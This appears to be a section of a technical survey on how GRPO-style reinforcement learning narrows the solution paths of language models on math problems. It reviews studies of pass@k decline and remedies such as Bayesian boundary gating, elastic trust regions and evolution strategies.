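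## Overtraining on solved problems: fewer solution paths at the same accuracy

The failures in the previous section were visible because reward fell. A model can also lose ways of solving problems while its accuracy holds steady and every update stays small. This happens when reinforcement learning keeps rewarding answers to problems the model can already solve.

### How a common solution crowds out a rare one

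Suppose a model has two correct ways to solve a problem, one it uses 30% of the time and one it uses 10% of the time. Its other answers are wrong. In a batch of samples, the common solution appears about three times as often as the rare one. Each correct answer gets the same reward, so the common solution gets about three times as much total reinforcement. It becomes more likely, appears even more often in the next batch, and gets a still larger share of the reinforcement.

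Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, put this into a formula for GRPO. If the two solutions have probabilities π₁ and π₂, one update changes the log of their ratio on average by

η × A × K × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the step size, A the advantage of a correct answer and K the number of samples. The change is positive whenever the first solution is more common. The table follows the example through training, assuming small steps and a separate adjustable score for each solution.

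| Share of correct answers | Common solution | Rare solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24 |

The rare solution becomes more likely at first, because probability moves from the wrong answers to both solutions. Later, the rare solution loses probability to the common one, although training never penalised it. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective would have kept the ratio of common to rare at three to one.

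If the model produces the rare solution 4% of the time, a batch of eight samples misses it 72% of the time, and at 1% the batch misses it 92% of the time. GRPO can't reward a solution that the model doesn't sample, so a solution this rare is unlikely to recover. In a toy model, Lochab and colleagues found that even when correct answers started out equally likely, chance differences between early batches grew until one arbitrary answer dominated.

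Losing solution paths on a solved problem does not lower pass@k on that problem. Pass@k falls only if the narrowing spreads to problems where the favoured approach fails.

### Twenty passes over the same problems

In the overtraining experiment described in the first section, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight answers per problem in each pass and using no KL penalty. Success on the training problems and accuracy on MATH-500 both rose during the first five passes, but after that only training success kept rising. Over the whole run, the share of training problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

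On two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### Why most updates can't raise pass@256

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this rate is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 0.01, and practically zero at p = 1/8. So if one of eight samples is correct, the model can almost certainly already solve the problem within 256 tries. The true success rate may be below 1/8, but if all rates were equally likely before sampling, the expected pass@256 is still 99.9%. Even in the first pass, most updates went to problems with at least one correct answer.

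The remaining problems are a mixed group. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will nearly always solve it at least once in 256 tries, but it will get all eight training samples wrong 66% of the time.

This argument shows that most updates can't raise pass@256 on the problem being trained, but practice on solved problems could still help with others. To test that, Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems with a given number of correct answers. Training only on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on the harder benchmarks, while training on problems with more correct answers could lower it.

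The result is weaker evidence of new solutions than it seems. In the runs without any correct answers, the model could learn only by making its sampled wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 may have risen just because this spread the model's probability over more answers.

### How narrowing reaches unsolved problems

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence that training on some problems reduces the variety of answers on others. They counted how many training questions a GRPO run had solved at least once, and compared this with how many the untrained model solved given the same number of samples. GRPO was ahead at first but eventually solved fewer questions. On the questions it hadn't solved, it also produced fewer distinct answers than the untrained model. GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, so training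 on other questions must have caused this loss of variety.

After reinforcement learning, a model can settle on a wrong answer to a problem it used to solve occasionally. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two contest problems that a model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Training improved the model's results on hard problems on average, but its success rate fell to zero on 2–3% of the problems it could originally solve, and these accounted for the whole loss in pass@k at large k. The trained model's answers to these problems ended normally and mostly agreed on one wrong result, often the original model's most common mistake. The trained model still failed most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

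The reward should discourage this kind of error on problems in the training set. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that training penalises the most common wrong answers most, which evens out the probabilities of the wrong answers. Yang's problems were new to the model, so training had not directly penalised wrong answers to them.

### Spending fewer updates on solved problems

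Chen and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian boundary gating (BBG), estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@16 from the number of correct answers in eight attempts, allowing for the uncertainty in so small a sample. A problem with no correct answers gets about three times the weight of a problem with one, and BBG skips problems with four or more. It also reduces the reward for correct answers to 0.3, following an earlier method, but keeps the full penalty for wrong ones.

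The table gives pass@1 and pass@256. The second and third rows use the same reduced reward without the gating.

| Version | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 / 96.2% | 28.5 / 78.5% | 24.4 / 80.9% | 7.4 / 53.3% |
| No gating, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4% | 38.5 / 73.7% | 38.9 / 77.9% | 9.7 / 53.3% |
| No gating, 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6% | 36.3 / 77.4% | 36.0 / 79.4% | 9.1 / 53.3% |
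| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6% | 37.1 / 78.5% | 37.1 / 81.1% | 9.9 / 63.3% |

BBG lowered pass@1 by one or two points on most of the benchmarks and kept pass@256 near its original level. The exception is AIME, where the ten-point gain amounts to three problems out of thirty in a single run. Stopping training after five passes recovered at least half of the lost pass@256 without a new method.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) treats a problem as hard if the untrained model gets all eight sampled answers wrong. For these problems, it replaces the GRPO loss with a KL penalty for diverging from the untrained model. In three runs on olympiad-level problems, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with GRPO. This method can preserve rare solutions but doesn't search for new ones.

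### Elastic trust regions and evolution strategies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, saw the model's answers narrow late in a GRPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 32 tries peaked, then fell as entropy approached zero. They attribute the drop to entropy collapse rather than ordinary overfitting, because 32 nearly identical answers are barely more likely to include a correct one than a single answer is. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and overfitting and narrowing occurred together in Chen and colleagues' run.

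Their method, elastic trust regions (ETR), replaces GRPO's fixed clipping width of 0.2 with

0.2 + 0.1 tanh(A) + 0.1 × 4p(1 − p)

where A is the answer's advantage and p the share of correct answers in the group. If one answer in eight is correct, its tokens can rise to about 1.34 times their old probability before clipping takes effect. If seven are correct, the limit is 1.28. Rare successes therefore get more room, as do problems that the model solves about half the time.

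| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of four benchmarks | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.7% | 54.9% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 67.0% |
| GRPO with a wider fixed range | 48.7% | 69.6% |
| ETR | 51.5% | 72.7% |

In the last column, GRPO finished below its own peak coverage but still well above the untrained model.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) compared GRPO with an evolution strategy, another way of learning from a verifier. An evolution strategy makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. The evolution strategy used 32 copies per update and GRPO used eight answers per problem, which matched the amount of computation.

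After two passes over GSM8K, GRPO scored below the untrained model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. The evolution strategy raised pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 on average. Both methods used the same problems and a verifier's reward, so the reward alone can't explain GRPO's loss of coverage. But GRPO also gained more at pass@1, so the evolution strategy may have kept more coverage partly because it changed the model's behaviour less. Stopping GRPO early and comparing the two methods at equal pass@1 would settle this.

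Narrowing may also come before a collapse in accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report late, abrupt drops in accuracy with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and with two kinds of divergence penalty added to GRPO. They argue that training concentrates on one strategy until the model has too few strategies left to solve varied problems. Narrowing doesn't always lead to collapse, since Chen and colleagues' model lost coverage for fifteen passes without losing accuracy.

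### New solutions or sharper old ones

In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that language models solve more problems before reinforcement learning than after it, if they get enough tries at each problem. They concluded that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Others have since found cases where it extends what a model can solve.

Some of the original evidence for sharpening was weak. Yang retested nine public models and found that only one narrowly met a statistical standard for both an early lead and a later deficit, and none did after correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length can also create or hide such a crossover, because untrained models run out of tokens more often. On 1,060 new problems with a generous limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind at between 11 and 63 tries, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear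 loss.

Yang's controlled experiment is the strongest recent evidence for sharpening. Four GRPO runs started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 3,000 new problems, the trained models fell behind the original at about 200 tries per problem and stayed behind up to 4,096. A model fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar limit on tasks that combine two steps. GRPO left pass@64 at 1% or less when the model had seen only single steps. When the model had already seen some combinations, GRPO raised pass@64 by 2.1 points but produced no detectable gain in pass@512.

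Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows when training can do more. Small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first one. They could do each perfectly but never solved a held-out problem that combined them, even in 64 tries. GRPO didn't help two of the three models. The third went from 0% to 50% at pass@64, and its logs showed that it had occasionally solved a training problem before GRPO began. After a little practice on combinations, all three models improved:

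| Qwen3-1.7B before GRPO | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| No combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

GRPO expanded coverage when the model sometimes happened to find a correct solution, and had no effect when it never did. Outside help can lead the model to its first correct solution. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), training with a teacher's guidance on 128 problems that the model couldn't solve raised pass@k on AIME at every k up to 256.

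The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the same checkpoint was first given supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning only sharpened its output distribution.

A model can also learn something useful from RL and still only tie with the original model at large k. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after GRPO on 120 AIME problems. Within 256 tries, the two solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%. But sharpening the original model's own probabilities didn't reproduce GRPO's gain in accuracy. Using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, at about 4% of positions,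 recovered 90.5% of that gain. This hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries. The trained model had learned useful token choices, but its lack of variety limited how many problems it could solve with them.

Chen and colleagues found that, by the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 held-out problems that the untrained model had never solved in 256 tries. But it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the untrained model had solved. The losses are better established than the gains, because 21 of the 38 newly solved problems were solved only once in 256 tries. If training hadn't changed the success rate on a problem, a single success across both sets of tries would come from the trained model half the time.

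### Easy problems and hard problems

In these GRPO runs, common correct solutions become more frequent and rare ones less so. Rao and colleagues warn of the opposite effect with best-of-N pairs, which push the model towards answers it almost never gives. The two claims can both be true, because the first compares correct solutions with each other and the second compares correct answers with wrong ones.

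On an easy problem, the best-of-N winner is a random correct sample. In the example with solutions at 30% and 10%, the winner is therefore the more common solution three times out of four, so preference training favours that solution much as GRPO does.

On a hard problem, every correct answer may be rare. Any method that learns to solve it has to make an unlikely answer more likely. If the model initially succeeds once in N tries, the shift in its output distribution needed to reach a fixed success rate grows roughly with log N. GRPO also moves probability towards a correct answer if it samples one, but when the model succeeds once in sixteen tries, a group of eight samples has no correct answer 60% of the time.

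A hard problem can then turn into an easy one with a single dominant solution. Suppose a model has two correct solutions, each with a probability of 1%. When sixteen samples contain at least one of these solutions, 92% of the time they contain only one of the two. Training makes that solution more common, so the next round samples it far more often than the other. Pulling the model towards a rare answer could therefore leave it relying on one reasoning path, as Rao and colleagues predict, but they didn't count the correct solutions per problem.
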